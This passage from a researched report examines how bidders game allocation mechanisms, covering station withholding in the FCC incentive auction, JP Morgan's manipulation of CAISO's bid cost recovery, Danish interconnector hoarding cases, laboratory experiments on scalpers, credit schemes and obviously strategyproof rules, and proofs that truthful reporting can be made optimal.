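Many stations shared an owner. Doraszelski and colleagues counted 1,670 eligible stations in the UHF band, the main television band, outside Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands. These stations had 482 owners, and in 124 of 202 local markets at least one owner held two or more stations. Most of the chains were much older than the auction, but three private equity firms bought 48 stations between 2011 and 2015, after the FCC had proposed the auction.

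| Firm | Stations bought | Sold in the auction | Sold soon afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| LocusPoint | 10 for $56 million | 2 for $15 million | 7 for $27 million |
| NRJ | 15 for $245 million | 7 for $640 million | 7 for $94 million |
| OTA | 23 for $79 million | 10 for $441 million | 12 for $38 million |

The Microeconomic Insights summary *Ownership concentration and strategic supply reduction* argues that this pattern fits supply reduction far better than simple resale for profit. These sales alone don't settle the matter, because the FCC didn't need every station, and an honest seller could also have ended up with several that it had to sell cheaply.

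To estimate the cost to the government, Doraszelski and colleagues first valued each station at the higher of two figures: its yearly cash flow times a multiple, the method industry buyers use, or the value of its bare licence and tower. They had advertising revenue for individual stations but only group averages and quartiles for cash flow, so they estimated each station's cash flow with a model fitted to those group figures. They inferred the multiples from station sales between 2003 and 2013. Their average estimate was $51 million per station.

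The model's estimates of station values were later checked against the prices at which single-station owners had left the real auction. The estimates were about right on average for stations valued by cash flow, but far too low for those valued by licence and tower. Errors for individual stations could be huge. The model valued the Los Angeles station KCBS at $3.3 billion, but its owner left the auction at $205 million.

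The simulation then ran the auction market by market, with 100 random draws of the stations' values. An owner of several stations in a market could bid honestly on each or withhold it from the start. The program tried every combination and kept the equilibria, the outcomes in which no owner could gain by changing its own choices. Simulating the 84 MHz target alone took 23,710 days of processor time. In one simulated draw for Philadelphia, NRJ withheld a tiny station, gave up $41 million of profit on it and gained $52 million on its other station. Total payouts in the city rose from $1.0 billion to $1.5 billion.

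Nationally, withholding raised payouts by 13.5% at the 84 MHz target, from $2.48 billion to $2.81 billion, and by 42.4% at 126 MHz. At the lower target, withholding an average of only 29 stations produced this increase. Owners with one station in a market gained almost as much in percentage terms as owners with several, since they received the higher prices without withholding anything themselves. Ten markets accounted for 96% of the increase, and Los Angeles alone for nearly half.

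An earlier draft by Doraszelski and colleagues put the range at 7.0% to 20.7%. The July 2024 draft already had the final figures of 13.5% and 42.4%. Both ends of the range roughly doubled for the same auction, so the result depends heavily on how the economists modelled values and bidding.

The simulation also predicted payouts of only $2.8 billion, while the FCC actually paid $10.1 billion, partly because it assumed every eligible station took part when only 54% did. With the real participants, predicted payouts rose to $4.8 billion, and withholding raised payouts by 9.8%. If withholding raised the real payouts by 10% to 13.5%, it would have added about $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion, but the simulation predicted less than half the real total, so its percentages may be wrong too. It also leaves out owners who withheld a station in one city to raise prices in a neighboring one. Letting NRJ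 do this with a single station in Harrisburg raised predicted payouts in Philadelphia by another 6.3%.

Withholding mostly transferred money from taxpayers to station owners. In the simulations, the FCC bought nearly the same stations with or without it. The economists write in their published summary that withholding may have left less spectrum for carriers, but in their full paper they doubt that the loss was sizeable. At the 108 MHz stage, station owners wanted twice what carriers offered, a gap much too wide for withholding to explain.

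### Eleven stations in Pittsburgh

The FCC later released the prices at which stations left the auction. *Supply Reduction in the Broadcast Incentive Auction*, an unfinished draft by Aperjis, Ausubel and Baranov (2019), matches them with later sales. OTA had paid $8.6 million for 11 Pittsburgh stations. It sold five in the auction for $73.9 million and withdrew the other six at prices between $8.8 million and $88.4 million, totalling $273 million. In November 2017, months after the auction, it sold five of those six together for $275,000. It appears to have let the sixth licence lapse.

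An honest owner would have withdrawn each station at roughly what it was worth to them. OTA's exit prices for the five stations it resold were almost a thousand times their resale prices. Aperjis and colleagues considered whether OTA had sold in a hurry to claim a tax loss before the year ended, but calculated that this could hardly raise the stations' true value above $1 million or $2 million. The timing of the withdrawals also fits supply reduction. OTA withdrew one Pittsburgh station in each of rounds 2, 3 and 4, when prices were still near their peak. None of its other Pittsburgh stations froze in those first rounds, so OTA paused, then withdrew three more in rounds 22, 23 and 32.

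This is much stronger evidence than code bids, because a sale on the open market measures value independently of the bids. It doesn't show how much OTA's exits added to the $73.9 million, which would require knowing when its five sold stations would otherwise have frozen.

Aperjis and colleagues also looked for the pattern across all 930 UHF stations that entered. About 39% interfered with another station entered by the same owner. These stations made up 17 of the 24 that left in the first round and 44 of the 75 that left by round ten. Over the whole auction, they were no more likely to leave than other stations, which suggests that their owners behaved unusually only at the start, when withholding pays most.

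Motive is harder to infer for a single owner without a later sale. Central Michigan University entered five stations and withdrew four of them in the first round. Aperjis and colleagues interpret this as a probable attempt to freeze the fifth, but a university might also have valued its broadcasts above any price it expected to get.

### Rules for owners of several stations

Doraszelski and colleagues propose that an owner that withholds a station would also have to withhold any other it owns with a larger broadcast volume. This targets the most profitable tactic, withholding a minor station to sell a major one for more. In the simulation, the rule cut the increase in payouts from 13.5% to 3.9% at the 84 MHz target and from 42.4% to 4.6% at 126 MHz. The economists didn't examine whether it would survive a legal challenge. Allowing more interference between stations would also help, because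 a withheld station would then block fewer others, but some viewers would lose their signal.

Aperjis and colleagues would replace the falling clock with a version of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule that treats all of an owner's stations as one bidder. The FCC would work out the cheapest way to reach its target without buying any of that owner's stations, and pay the owner for the saving its stations make possible. Under this rule, withholding a station can't raise the owner's total profit. In their worked markets, with two owners and six stations, the rule cost the government far less than the clock auction did when owners withheld stations.

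The rule works only if the FCC can reach its target even if any one owner sells nothing. In the three-station example, the FCC can't reach it without buying from A, because A's two stations don't both fit on the one channel. The payment to A would have no upper limit, so the FCC would have to cap it.

Both remedies also depend on knowing who owns each station. Aperjis and colleagues found that some companies had entered under several names, which had to be matched by hand from public filings. The matching raised their count of stations that interfered with another station of the same owner from 251 to 366. If a rule treated owners of several stations less favourably, more of them would have a reason to split their holdings on paper, a form of false-name bidding.

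### Raising a rival's price

The tactics described so far aim to get the bidder a better price. In a combinatorial clock auction, which several other countries have used to sell spectrum, a bidder can instead make its rival pay more. In the first phase, prices rise while bidders state how much spectrum they want. In the final phase, they submit sealed bids for packages of licences. Each winner usually pays close to the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves price, which is the value the other bidders lose because that winner took part.

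Suppose two carriers, North and South, compete for two identical blocks. Each values one block at 50 and two at 70.

| | South bids 70 for both blocks (true) | South bids 95 for both blocks (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | one block each | one block each |
| North pays | 20 | 45 |
| South pays | 20 | 20 |

Giving each bidder one block yields total bids of 100, more than South's truthful or exaggerated bid for both blocks. Without North, South would win both, so North pays South's bid for two blocks minus its bid for one. South's exaggeration raises that price from 20 to 45. If North competes with South for customers and has a limited budget, the higher price weakens North, which benefits South. Even a strategyproof auction can permit this, because the lie doesn't change what South wins or pays.

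South risks winning both blocks. If North had bid only 40 for one block, South's false bid would have won, and South would have paid 70 for two blocks worth 70 instead of making a profit of 20 on one. The first phase reduces this risk because South can see how much North still wants as prices rise. Activity rules usually tie final bids to earlier requests, so South would also have to keep asking for two blocks during the first phase. In a theoretical analysis cited by Doraszelski and colleagues, Levin and Skrzypacz found equilibria with this kind of predatory bidding and traced them to the auction's two-stage design.

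An auction record would reveal little about whether a carrier had done this. South's bid of 95 would look like an ordinary losing bid from a company that wanted more spectrum. OTA's later sales exposed its exit prices, but South never owns the second block, so it can't reveal the block's value by selling it.

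## Electricity markets: enforcement cases against bidders who exploited an optimisation program

Regulators in the United States and Europe have punished bidders for gaming electricity markets. In California, JP Morgan traders found bids that caused the grid operator's program to switch on uneconomic power plants, which the operator then had to pay well above the market price. In Denmark, two companies blocked cross-border power lines by trading with themselves. Both allocation programs used fixed rules that were not learned from data.

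### How the program chooses power plants

A grid operator has to keep generation equal to consumption at every moment. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees American wholesale power markets, explains how California's operator, CAISO, chose plants in 2010:

1. Each plant's owner submits two kinds of price. One is a lump sum for an hour at minimum output, the lowest level at which the plant runs reliably. The other is a price per megawatt-hour (MWh) for anything above that.
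2. The day before delivery, the program schedules the plants that look cheapest, within physical limits such as how fast each can change its output.
3. Scheduled plants normally receive the market price at their location, even if they bid less.
4. On the day itself, the program runs again with new bids. An owner can buy back some of the energy it sold the day before and produce less.

Power plants can't run below their minimum output, and many must stay on for hours once started. The grid operator may therefore need a plant for the evening peak even though the market price won't cover its costs for the rest of the day. If owners had to bear that loss, they would stay out of the market or inflate their bids, so the operator guarantees each scheduled plant at least the price it bid. If a plant bids $50 per MWh and the market price is $30, the operator pays it an extra $20 per MWh. CAISO's main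 guarantee was called bid cost recovery.

The "cost" in that name was the price the owner had submitted, not what it had spent. CAISO let owners charge up to twice a plant's estimated cost for minimum output. For energy above the minimum, they could bid from −$30 to $750 per MWh, and the upper limit later rose to $1,000. Under such a guarantee, an owner gains by overstating its costs as long as the program still selects its plant.

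### JP Morgan's cheap-looking bids

When JP Morgan took over the investment bank Bear Stearns in 2008, it acquired the right to sell power from a group of old gas-fired plants in southern California, for about $170 million a year in rent. Running them usually cost more than the day-ahead price, which averaged $30 to $35 per megawatt-hour. To gain experience before the first of them returned from a sublease in 2011, JP Morgan rented two similar units at Huntington Beach. CAISO rarely used these units, and they lost money for eight months.

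In September 2010 the traders began pricing one Huntington Beach unit's minimum output of 91 MW at $8,199 an hour (about $90 per MWh), the most CAISO allowed. They priced everything above that, up to about 225 MW, at −$30 per MWh, offering to pay CAISO to take the power. An hour at full output therefore appeared to cost $8,199 minus 134 × $30, or $4,179, which is about $19 per MWh. This was well below the market price, so the program typically scheduled the unit above its minimum.

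The next day, the traders bid to buy back the extra energy at about 120% of the day-ahead price, usually just enough to win. The unit then dropped to its minimum output, so CAISO got the $90 energy and little or none of the −$30 energy that had made the bid look cheap.

CAISO's guarantee formula made this more profitable. It included a factor that measured how much of its scheduled extra energy a plant had produced. When the factor was zero, the negative bids no longer did much to reduce the guarantee payment. JP Morgan also collected its full bid for the minimum output on top of the market revenue for the same energy. On 22 September 2010, the accounts for one unit were as follows:

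| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sales in the day-ahead market | $143,930 |
| Energy bought back on the day | −$71,968 |
| Gas and operating costs | −$106,567 |
| Result at market prices | −$34,605 |
| Bid cost recovery | $159,987 |
| Profit before rent | $125,382 |

Over six months, the two units lost $7.6 million at market prices and received $34.6 million in guarantee payments.

FERC's staff identified 12 such strategies between September 2010 and November 2012. Several exploited the physical limits the program had to work within. In one, the traders bid −$30 for the last hours of the day, so the program scheduled their plants at high output. The next morning they bid $999 for the hours from midnight to 2 a.m. The plants couldn't shut down instantly, so CAISO had to pay $999 for power that was worth about $12.

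Another strategy exploited the staff who backed up the program. The traders sold reserve services for $1, then submitted bids that lowered the plants' output too far to provide them. CAISO's dispatchers had to order the plants back up by hand and pay $999 for the energy.

In Michigan the traders misreported a physical characteristic of their plant, its minimum running time. After learning that MISO, the regional grid operator, had scheduled the plant for a Sunday evening, they raised the stated minimum for the next day from four hours to 20 and most of the plant's prices to $1,000. MISO would have owed about $2.5 million for power that took $123,000 of gas to produce, but an operator intervened manually. FERC's staff found that only this strategy breached a specific market rule, since the California prices were all within the permitted range.

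### The settlement and the rule changes

FERC's staff concluded that JP Morgan had designed bids that "falsely appeared economic" to the market software, and that its traders had tested the software until they could usually predict its response. According to an internal presentation from January 2011, the new strategy "captured" bid cost recovery revenue. When CAISO's market monitors asked about the bids that spring, the traders said they wanted the plants scheduled and able to respond to prices on the day, but didn't mention the bid cost recovery guarantee.

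JP Morgan settled in July 2013 for $410 million: a $285 million penalty and $125 million in alleged profits and interest. It admitted the facts about its bids and payments but neither admitted nor denied breaking the law. The day after the settlement, Markey and Warren (2013), in *Letter to FERC from Senators Markey and Warren*, asked whether FERC would release its full staff report and why it had taken no action against the executives involved. In a separate case, FERC's *Order Suspending Market-Based Rate Authority* (2012) had already barred the unit from selling at market rates for six months because of statements it had made to regulators.

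The settlement left open how a bidder can tell a legal bid from a fraudulent one when both are within the limits. FERC argues that the ban on manipulation has to be broad because no list of offences could anticipate every scheme. Its staff focused on the purpose of the bids, which were expected to lose money at market prices and make money only through the guarantee. That test worked because the losses were clear, but it would be harder to apply to a bid that earned a little in the market and a little more from the guarantee.

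The operators also had to change their rules repeatedly. In late March 2011, CAISO asked FERC to close the first loophole, and by early April the traders were using the midnight bids. JP Morgan bid its plants at cost from July 2011 to February 2012, then let the same team return with four new strategies. Its conduct prompted five rule changes in two years. FERC made each change effective from the filing date or another early date, so that bidders couldn't exploit the loophole while FERC deliberated. According to FERC, ten of the 12 strategies began while its staff were investigating.

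The weakness was in the payment rules. A better optimisation program would not have solved the problem, because the plants often were the cheapest choice at the reported prices. The midnight bids are a partial exception because they depended on the program scheduling one day at a time, but they too would have earned little if CAISO had paid the market price for energy produced while a plant was shutting down.

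### Blocking cross-border lines in Europe

Europe's intraday market lets traders adjust their purchases and sales until shortly before delivery. A program matches a seller in one price area with a buyer in another whenever the line between them has spare capacity, and the match reserves that capacity. At the time of the Danish cases, traders did not pay separately for it.

Suppose a line from a cheap area to an expensive one has 100 MW free for an hour. A trader has 30 MWh to sell in the expensive area, but sellers across the border offer power at €40. It places an order to sell 100 MWh in the cheap area and another to buy 100 MWh in the expensive one, at a price where the two match. The trader has only traded with itself, but the line is now full and buyers can no longer reach the €40 offers. It sells its 30 MWh at €55 and then reverses the first trade, which frees the line. It gains €450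 at almost no cost, and the line may have stood empty while cheaper power was available. (The prices are invented.)

The EU's 2011 regulation on energy trading, REMIT, bans orders that give misleading signals about supply, demand or price. In March 2018, the EU Agency for the Cooperation of Energy Regulators (ACER) issued guidance on how this ban applies to transmission capacity. *Capacity hoarding in interconnector markets* (2026), by the British energy regulator Ofgem, quotes ACER's definition of hoarding as acquiring available capacity "without using it or without using it effectively". Applying this definition requires judgement, because a trader whose plans have changed may also leave capacity unused. Hoarding is much easier to infer when the trader has traded with itself.

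Denmark has punished this conduct three times. The Danish Utility Regulator's *Energi Danmark pays fine for manipulation with the electricity market* (2018) describes the first case. Mondo Visione, a financial news site, published ACER's statement on the second, and ACER's *REMIT breach* (2025) covers the third.

| Company | Conduct | Gain | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energi Danmark | ten counts in 2015 | DKK 354,000, confiscated | DKK 750,000 |
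| Neas Energy | four instances in 2015 | confiscated, amount not stated | DKK 150,000 |
| Energi Danmark | five counts and one attempt on 3 January 2020 | DKK 80,693 | DKK 380,000 |

The largest of these fines was about €100,000. Both companies accepted their fines without appealing, so no court tested ACER's interpretation in these cases. Energi Danmark committed its second offence only 13 months after accepting the first fine, and the regulator treated this as an aggravating circumstance. The second fine came more than five years after the conduct.

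A price for capacity would make blocking a line more expensive. In 2018, EU regulators reached an agreement on the grid operators' proposed method for pricing intraday cross-border capacity (Energy Regulators' Forum, 2018). But Britain's experience suggests a price isn't enough. Traders there buy capacity at auction on the undersea cables to the continent, then offer to move power for the national grid operator, NESO, when it needs to balance the system. In 2025 NESO bought about 1 TWh this way for around £160 million, an average of £160 per MWh, but some trades since 2022 have cost more than £1,000 per MWh.

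Ofgem found that some of the extreme offers came from traders who controlled so much of the capacity that NESO probably had little choice but to deal with them. A trader who expects such a sale can afford to pay for the capacity. Ofgem accepts that market conditions abroad or a late request can also explain high prices. It reports no case against any trader in its note. It tells traders to bid only for capacity they reasonably expect to use, and to offer the price they would have charged without a decisive share, though they can only estimate that price.

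Gas capacity auctions have had similar problems. According to ACER's *REMIT breach* (2025), the French regulator fined Danske Commodities €8 million and Equinor €4 million for manipulating annual auctions of capacity between France and Spain.

### Punishment as a safeguard

Punishment after the fact can reach tricks that nobody foresaw when writing the rules, which is its main advantage over patching a formula. It deters only if bidders expect to lose more than they gain. JP Morgan paid $410 million, including the return of about $125 million in gains. A firm that expected those figures and cared only about money would profit on average if its chance of being caught were below about 30%. The same threshold is about 32% for Energi Danmark's first case and about 20% for its second. These estimates omit legal costs and damage to reputation, which would strengthen the deterrent, and any gains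 that regulators failed to count, which would weaken it.

Nobody knows how likely manipulative bidders are to be caught. JP Morgan's scheme was conspicuous because CAISO calculated the guarantee payments and because two units that had rarely run suddenly received millions of dollars a month. CAISO's *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers* (2013) credits the operator's own market monitoring. If the traders had inflated the bids of plants that would have run anyway, the payments would have been smaller and much harder to distinguish from ordinary costs. Enforcement records therefore overrepresent conduct that is large, repeated or clumsy.

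In Europe, power exchanges and brokers must report suspicious trades. ACER's *National regulatory authorities' activities related to suspicious transactions and order reports* (2026) counts 204 such reports in 2025, twice as many as in 2024. Much of the increase came from closer attention to some markets and from reports about a separate offence, the failure to disclose inside information, so it doesn't show that manipulation doubled. Regulators had taken only 22% of the resulting cases past an initial review by the end of January 2026, and some blamed staff shortages, poor IT systems and short time limits for prosecution. At the end of June 2026, 453 cases were under review, many of which may turn out to be innocent, according to ACER (2026). ACER is also adapting its surveillance to algorithmic trading.

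Enforcement also depends on regulators' legal powers. ACER's *REMIT Quarterly Q4 2025* describes its new authority to inspect premises and take statements, though national regulators will still decide whether anyone broke the rules. The US Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in *SEC v. Jarkesy* strengthened the argument that FERC can't constitutionally enforce its ban on manipulation before its own administrative judges. A&O Shearman's law firm note *Energy Company Settles Long-Running Dispute With FERC After Jarkesy Decision* (2025) describes a gas company that had long made this argument and, in January 2025, settled a dispute that had been running since 2016.

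Even successful cases measure the harm poorly. The money JP Morgan returned had mostly been a transfer from electricity customers, whereas the welfare loss was the extra cost of running old plants while cheaper ones stood idle. FERC's staff found that the bids had displaced other generation and changed market prices, but the settlement does not quantify either effect.

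## Laboratory experiments with people

Experimenters assign each participant a value, so they can measure misreporting directly, while flight and bid records give only indirect evidence of it. The experiments in this section tested people, mostly students and online workers, under fixed allocation rules. They cover free appointments, bidding with credits, and auctions in which a truthful bid is always best.

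### Scalpers and free appointments

Many public offices let people book free appointments online, first come, first served. Scalpers use software that watches the website and books slots as soon as they appear. They book under invented names, find a buyer, then cancel the booking and immediately rebook the slot in the buyer's name, so the buyer passes the identity check at the office. *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems* (Hakimov, Heller and colleagues, 2019) reports that people paid scalpers up to $500 for an appointment at the German consulates in Beirut, Tehran and Shanghai. Scalpers didn't always cancel the bookings they failed to sell, so some slots went unused. The German Foreign Office tried delaying the release of cancelled slots, adding more slots and hiring private firms, but scalping continued.

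Hakimov and colleagues proposed a batch system instead. The website collects requests for a day, at most one per person, and draws lots in the evening if there are too many. A cancelled appointment goes into the next day's draw.

If 100 people enter a draw for 50 appointments, each has a 50% chance. If one of them pays a scalper, he can only enter her name in the same draw, which gives her the same 50% chance. He could add thousands of invented names and win nearly every appointment, but he couldn't transfer them to his customers, because a cancelled appointment goes into the next draw.

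The batch system works only if it removes both of the scalper's advantages. If speed still counted, customers would pay him to book in their names, and if offices didn't check names, he could flood the draw with entries and sell the slots he won. The American Economic Association's *Black market for appointments* (2021) therefore notes that the system probably wouldn't work for concerts and big sporting events, where checking every visitor's identity is too burdensome.

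A refundable deposit is a weaker remedy. In the online appendix to the published paper, Hakimov and colleagues give an example with 15 slots and 20 applicants, who value a slot at between 10 and 100. With a deposit of 2 per slot, a scalper with costs of 100 still enters and charges 28. An applicant who values a slot at 36 pays because this raises her chance of getting one from 21% to 97%.

The experiment had 240 participants in 40 groups of six, each with one scalper and five applicants. Four appointments were available in each round, and either three or all five applicants wanted one. An appointment was worth between 50 and 100 points to an applicant, and a scalper paid 150 points to enter the market. Each group played 40 rounds, in blocks of five, and met every combination of rule and demand twice. These are the results from the second time:

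| Rule | Applicants | Scalpers who entered | Scalpers' average profit | Applicants' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 5 | 79% | 22.8 | 37 |
| First come, first served | 3 | 47% | negative | 55 |
| Batch lottery | 5 | 20.5% | −22.7 | 69 |
| Batch lottery | 3 | 7.5% | −10 | 74 |

(The payoffs with five applicants allow for the fact that one of them must go without.)

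Most of the scalpers who left under the lottery came back when first come, first served returned later in the session. This suggests that they hadn't left simply because they had learned that scalping was hard, which was possible because every group played first come, first served before the lottery.

Under the old rule with five applicants, theory predicted that scalpers would earn about 70 points, three times what they did earn. They earned less partly because applicants refused to buy in 24% of the cases where the price was below their value, giving up 16 points on average. Hakimov and colleagues interpret these refusals as an attempt to discourage scalpers from entering or charging high prices.

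The lottery assigns slots regardless of how much applicants value them, whereas a scalper sells to those willing to pay his price. Applicants were ranked from 1 (highest value) to 5. When five people applied and all four slots were filled, the average rank of those who got slots was only slightly better under first come, first served (2.88) than under the lottery (3.01). The gap was wider in the rounds when only two applicants got a slot (2.10 against 3.07).

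In France, a 2021 IPP policy brief proposed the batch system for foreigners' appointments at prefectures. The system could also suit leftover train paths, which Germany's click&ride app gives to whoever asks first, though freight companies that decide late may not be able to wait for a draw. It would be a poor fit for airport slots, because a lottery would remove the reward for speed but airlines would still have a strong incentive to request too many. Each applicant in the experiment wanted one appointment and could request only one, whereas an airline wants many slots and can sell some of them.

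### Bidding with credits

A lottery also doesn't distinguish urgent requests from routine ones. Credits are one way to do this without money. As in Mirage, bidders spend credits to win, and the credits they spend go back to the whole group. In theory, if everyone bids optimally, such a scheme serves the more urgent request almost every time. American food banks bid for donated food in a similar way.

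In *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* (2024), Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues tested a credit scheme on 400 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants played 50 rounds in 20 groups of 20, and each person started with nine credits. In each round, the program paired participants at random and privately told each one how many points they would get for winning, which was 1 in an ordinary round. The higher bidder won the points and gave up the credits they had bid. The program then divided all these credits equally among the group.

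The experiment varied the urgent rounds and the bidding rules. Urgent rounds were either frequent and moderate (half of all rounds, worth 5 points) or rare and severe (a quarter of rounds, worth 9 points). Participants either could bid any amount they held or were limited to bidding nothing or half their credits. Five groups played each of the four combinations.

The baseline was random allocation. This is a weak baseline, but an allocator that simply asks people how urgent their need is does no better, because everyone will claim the highest urgency. Taking turns also did no better in simulations. The best possible gain depends on how often urgent rounds occur. If they are frequent, always serving the needier of two people yields an average of 4 points per pair, against 3 for random allocation. If they are rare, it yields 4.5.

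| Urgent rounds | Bids allowed | Average gain over random | Best possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, moderate | zero or half | 5.1% | 33% |
| Frequent, moderate | any amount | 5.4% | 33% |
| Rare, severe | zero or half | 10.7% | 50% |
| Rare, severe | any amount | 8.3% | 50% |

Nineteen of the 20 groups did better than random allocation, and the other did 0.9% worse. But participants achieved only about a sixth to a fifth of the possible gain. In the abstract of their December 2024 version, Elokda and colleagues recommended the two-choice bids as particularly effective, but the current analysis shows no significant difference overall between the two ways of bidding. With five groups per combination, the experiment could have detected only very large differences between groups.

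The main losers were people who stopped playing. The program bid zero for any participant who had missed more than six actions in a row, and 23 of the 400 dropped out this way. The worst-scoring tenth of participants typically scored 52% less than they would have averaged under random allocation. Under random allocation, the worst-scoring tenth would have fallen 34% below that average. Without the dropouts, the worst tenth fell 30% below it, which was statistically no different from chance. Every other tenth did better than its counterpart under random allocation.

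But leaving out the dropouts makes the scheme look better than it was. Anyone paired with a dropout could win for a single credit, so some of the active players' gains came from the dropouts' losses. A small airline or research group without the staff to bid every day could lose in the same way.

Participants wasted credits mainly by bidding too much in ordinary rounds, where the median bid was 3, compared with 4 in urgent rounds. Bidding too much is a way of overstating need, but under this scheme it hurts the bidder, who has fewer credits left for urgent requests. Participants whose bids were on average within about one credit of the optimum earned nearly the full theoretical gain, and those who were two credits off earned about half of it.

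Training seems to matter a lot. Elokda and colleagues also ran the scheme with 28 graduate students from a game theory class, with frequent urgent rounds and free choice of bids. The students' median gain was 37%, compared with 13% for the online participants under the same rules.

### Mistakes when the truth is best

People cannot gain by misreporting under a strategyproof rule, but many do it anyway. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, compared two auctions that should produce the same result. In the sealed format, everyone submits one bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In the ascending format, the price rises on a clock, bidders drop out when they like, and the last one left pays the price at which the clock stopped. In both, bidders do best by going up to their true value and no further.

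The study had 144 participants in 36 groups of four, with half the groups using each format. The prize was worth between $10 and $130 to each participant. Li measured the gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest true value, which would be zero if everyone bid truthfully.

| Auction | Rounds | Average gap, sealed | Average gap, ascending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
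| Standard | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Unfamiliar variant | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| Unfamiliar variant | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |

With truthful bids, the winner's expected profit would have been about $4, which is less than the errors in the standard sealed auction. In the unfamiliar variant, the highest bidder won only by beating the second-highest bid by a random amount of up to $3, and paid the second-highest bid plus that amount. Li added this variant to check whether people did better in ascending auctions only because they had seen them before.

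Li's explanation is that the ascending auction is obviously strategyproof. A rule has this property if, at any point where a bidder might first depart from the truthful strategy, the best possible outcome of departing is no better than the worst possible outcome of staying truthful.

Suppose the prize is worth $10 to a bidder. In the ascending auction, with the price at $7, dropping out yields nothing, while staying in until $10 yields nothing at worst and perhaps a profit. In the sealed auction, whenever a bid of $11 wins at $6, a bid of $10 does too, but a bidder has to work through the rivals' possible bids one by one to see that. Otherwise exaggerating can look better, because a bid of $11 might win the prize for $6, a profit of $4, while a bid of $10 might lose, so the best result of exaggerating beats the worst result of honesty. Li proves that people who can't reason case by case can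 still recognise the truthful strategy as best under exactly the rules that are obviously strategyproof.

The same groups also competed for four prizes worth up to $1.25 each, with priority set at random. In one version, everyone ranked the prizes in advance and a program gave each person, in order of priority, the highest-ranked prize still available. In the other, people picked in turn. The ranked version ended with the wrong allocation in 36% of games, compared with 7% when people picked in turn. The most common error was to list the second-best prize first, presumably because people believed that asking for the best one would waste a choice.

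Li then had 404 new participants play one game each, with prizes of up to $15. The game went wrong in 40% of the 48 games where participants submitted ranked lists, and in 8% of the 53 games where they picked in turn. People who submitted a wrong list lost $2.30 on average.

People make such mistakes in real markets too. Li cites a 2016 working paper by Hassidim and colleagues on Israel's matching system for graduate programmes in psychology. Some programmes offered the same place with or without a scholarship, and applicants could rank the two separately. Some ranked the place without the scholarship higher, although the matching rule was strategyproof and the scholarship had no conditions. This is recognisable as an error even without assigned values, since hardly anyone prefers less money. It may not have harmed some of them, though, because a weak applicant with no chance of a scholarship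 would have got the same place either way.

A second advantage of obviously strategyproof rules is that each bidder can check the allocator's promises to it. In a sealed second-price auction, the seller could invent a second-highest bid and the winner would never know. Li proves that an allocator can run a rule using only promises that each bidder can check for itself if and only if the rule is obviously strategyproof. Airlines that cannot see how an allocator's software works might value this even if they never make bidding mistakes.

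Obviously strategyproof rules are not always available. Li shows that top trading cycles, a standard method for trading items that participants already own, has no obviously strategyproof version when three or more people take part. The FCC's falling-price auction for television stations was obviously strategyproof, but only for owners of a single station.

### Airlines, carriers and software bidders

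Airlines and mobile carriers have far more than $15 at stake. Higher stakes alone may not remove the mistakes, since Li's twelvefold increase in prizes left the error rate in the ranked game at 40%, close to the 44% in the first round with small prizes. Large companies can also hire experts, and the results from game theory students suggest that expertise helps much more than higher stakes. Li accepts that obviously strategyproof rules are unnecessary when bidders are expert strategists and a trusted outsider audits the process.

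Companies also get more practice, but practice helps only if the results are informative. In *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch find that learning depends largely on how the operator presents the feedback. An airline requests slots twice a year and seldom learns which slots a different request would have won. But a power plant's owner sees results every day, which helped JP Morgan's traders learn to predict the market software.

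Experts are more likely than novices to report truthfully under a strategyproof rule, and more likely to game any other rule. Mirage's users, who were computer researchers, found a new trick within days of a rule change. Corporate bidders are less likely than students to refuse a profitable purchase out of resentment, so scalpers who sell to companies might earn more than those in the experiment.

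The laboratory results apply least well to known rivals who compete repeatedly. The booking experiment gave applicants new identities every round, and the credit experiment paired strangers without naming them. Participants could not punish a particular opponent, as US West punished McLeod, or reach an understanding about who would bid for what. Those in the credit experiment also had equal budgets and the same odds of urgency, whereas a hub airline and a carrier with one daily flight differ in both. If an allocator shared payments equally among accounts, a company could collect more by opening several, a tactic called false-name bidding. The experimenters limited this risk by admitting only one person per block of internet addresses.

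A software bidder that computes its best bid case by case wouldn't need a rising clock to find the truthful bid. Its owner would still have to believe that the rule is strategyproof, and an announcement may not be enough to convince them. Li notes that Google's advertising materials once seemed to imply that its search advertising auctions were strategyproof when they weren't. Language models could explain such rules to bidders, if their advice is sound. Software makes first come, first served worse, because a program that can request capacity within milliseconds has the same advantage over a human planner that the scalpers had over visa applicants.

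## Proofs for allocation with payments: when truth is the best report

An allocator that can charge money can make it best for any bidder acting alone to report truthfully. The proofs take a few lines and cover every false report a bidder could make, which no experiment can do. But they rely on conditions that many real allocators don't meet, such as that the allocator optimises exactly, that bidders have ample budgets and that each bidder has only one identity.

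### Monotone rules and critical payments

The simplest case is a bidder that wants one particular bundle, such as an airline that needs a departure slot in Singapore and the matching arrival slot in Sydney and has no use for either alone. Economists describe such a bidder as single-minded. It reports the bundle and its value, and it can lie about both. Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham, in *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions*, prove that it can never gain by lying if the allocator meets four conditions:

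1. A bidder receives exactly the bundle it asked for, or nothing.
2. A winner would still win if it reported a higher value or asked for only part of its bundle. A rule with this property is monotone.
3. Each winner pays its critical payment.
4. Losers pay nothing.

As in the second-price auction, lying about the value doesn't help, because the critical payment depends only on the other bids. Lying about the bundle doesn't help either. Asking for less leaves the bidder with something it can't use, and asking for more can't lower the price, because any value that wins the larger bundle would also win the smaller one.

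Any other price would give some bidder a reason to lie. Suppose the critical payment is 5. If the winner paid 4 instead, a bidder with a value of 4.50 would not win by reporting truthfully, but would gain 0.50 by reporting 6. If the winner paid 6, a bidder with a value of 5.50 would win by reporting truthfully but lose 0.50, so it would do better to report 4 and not win.

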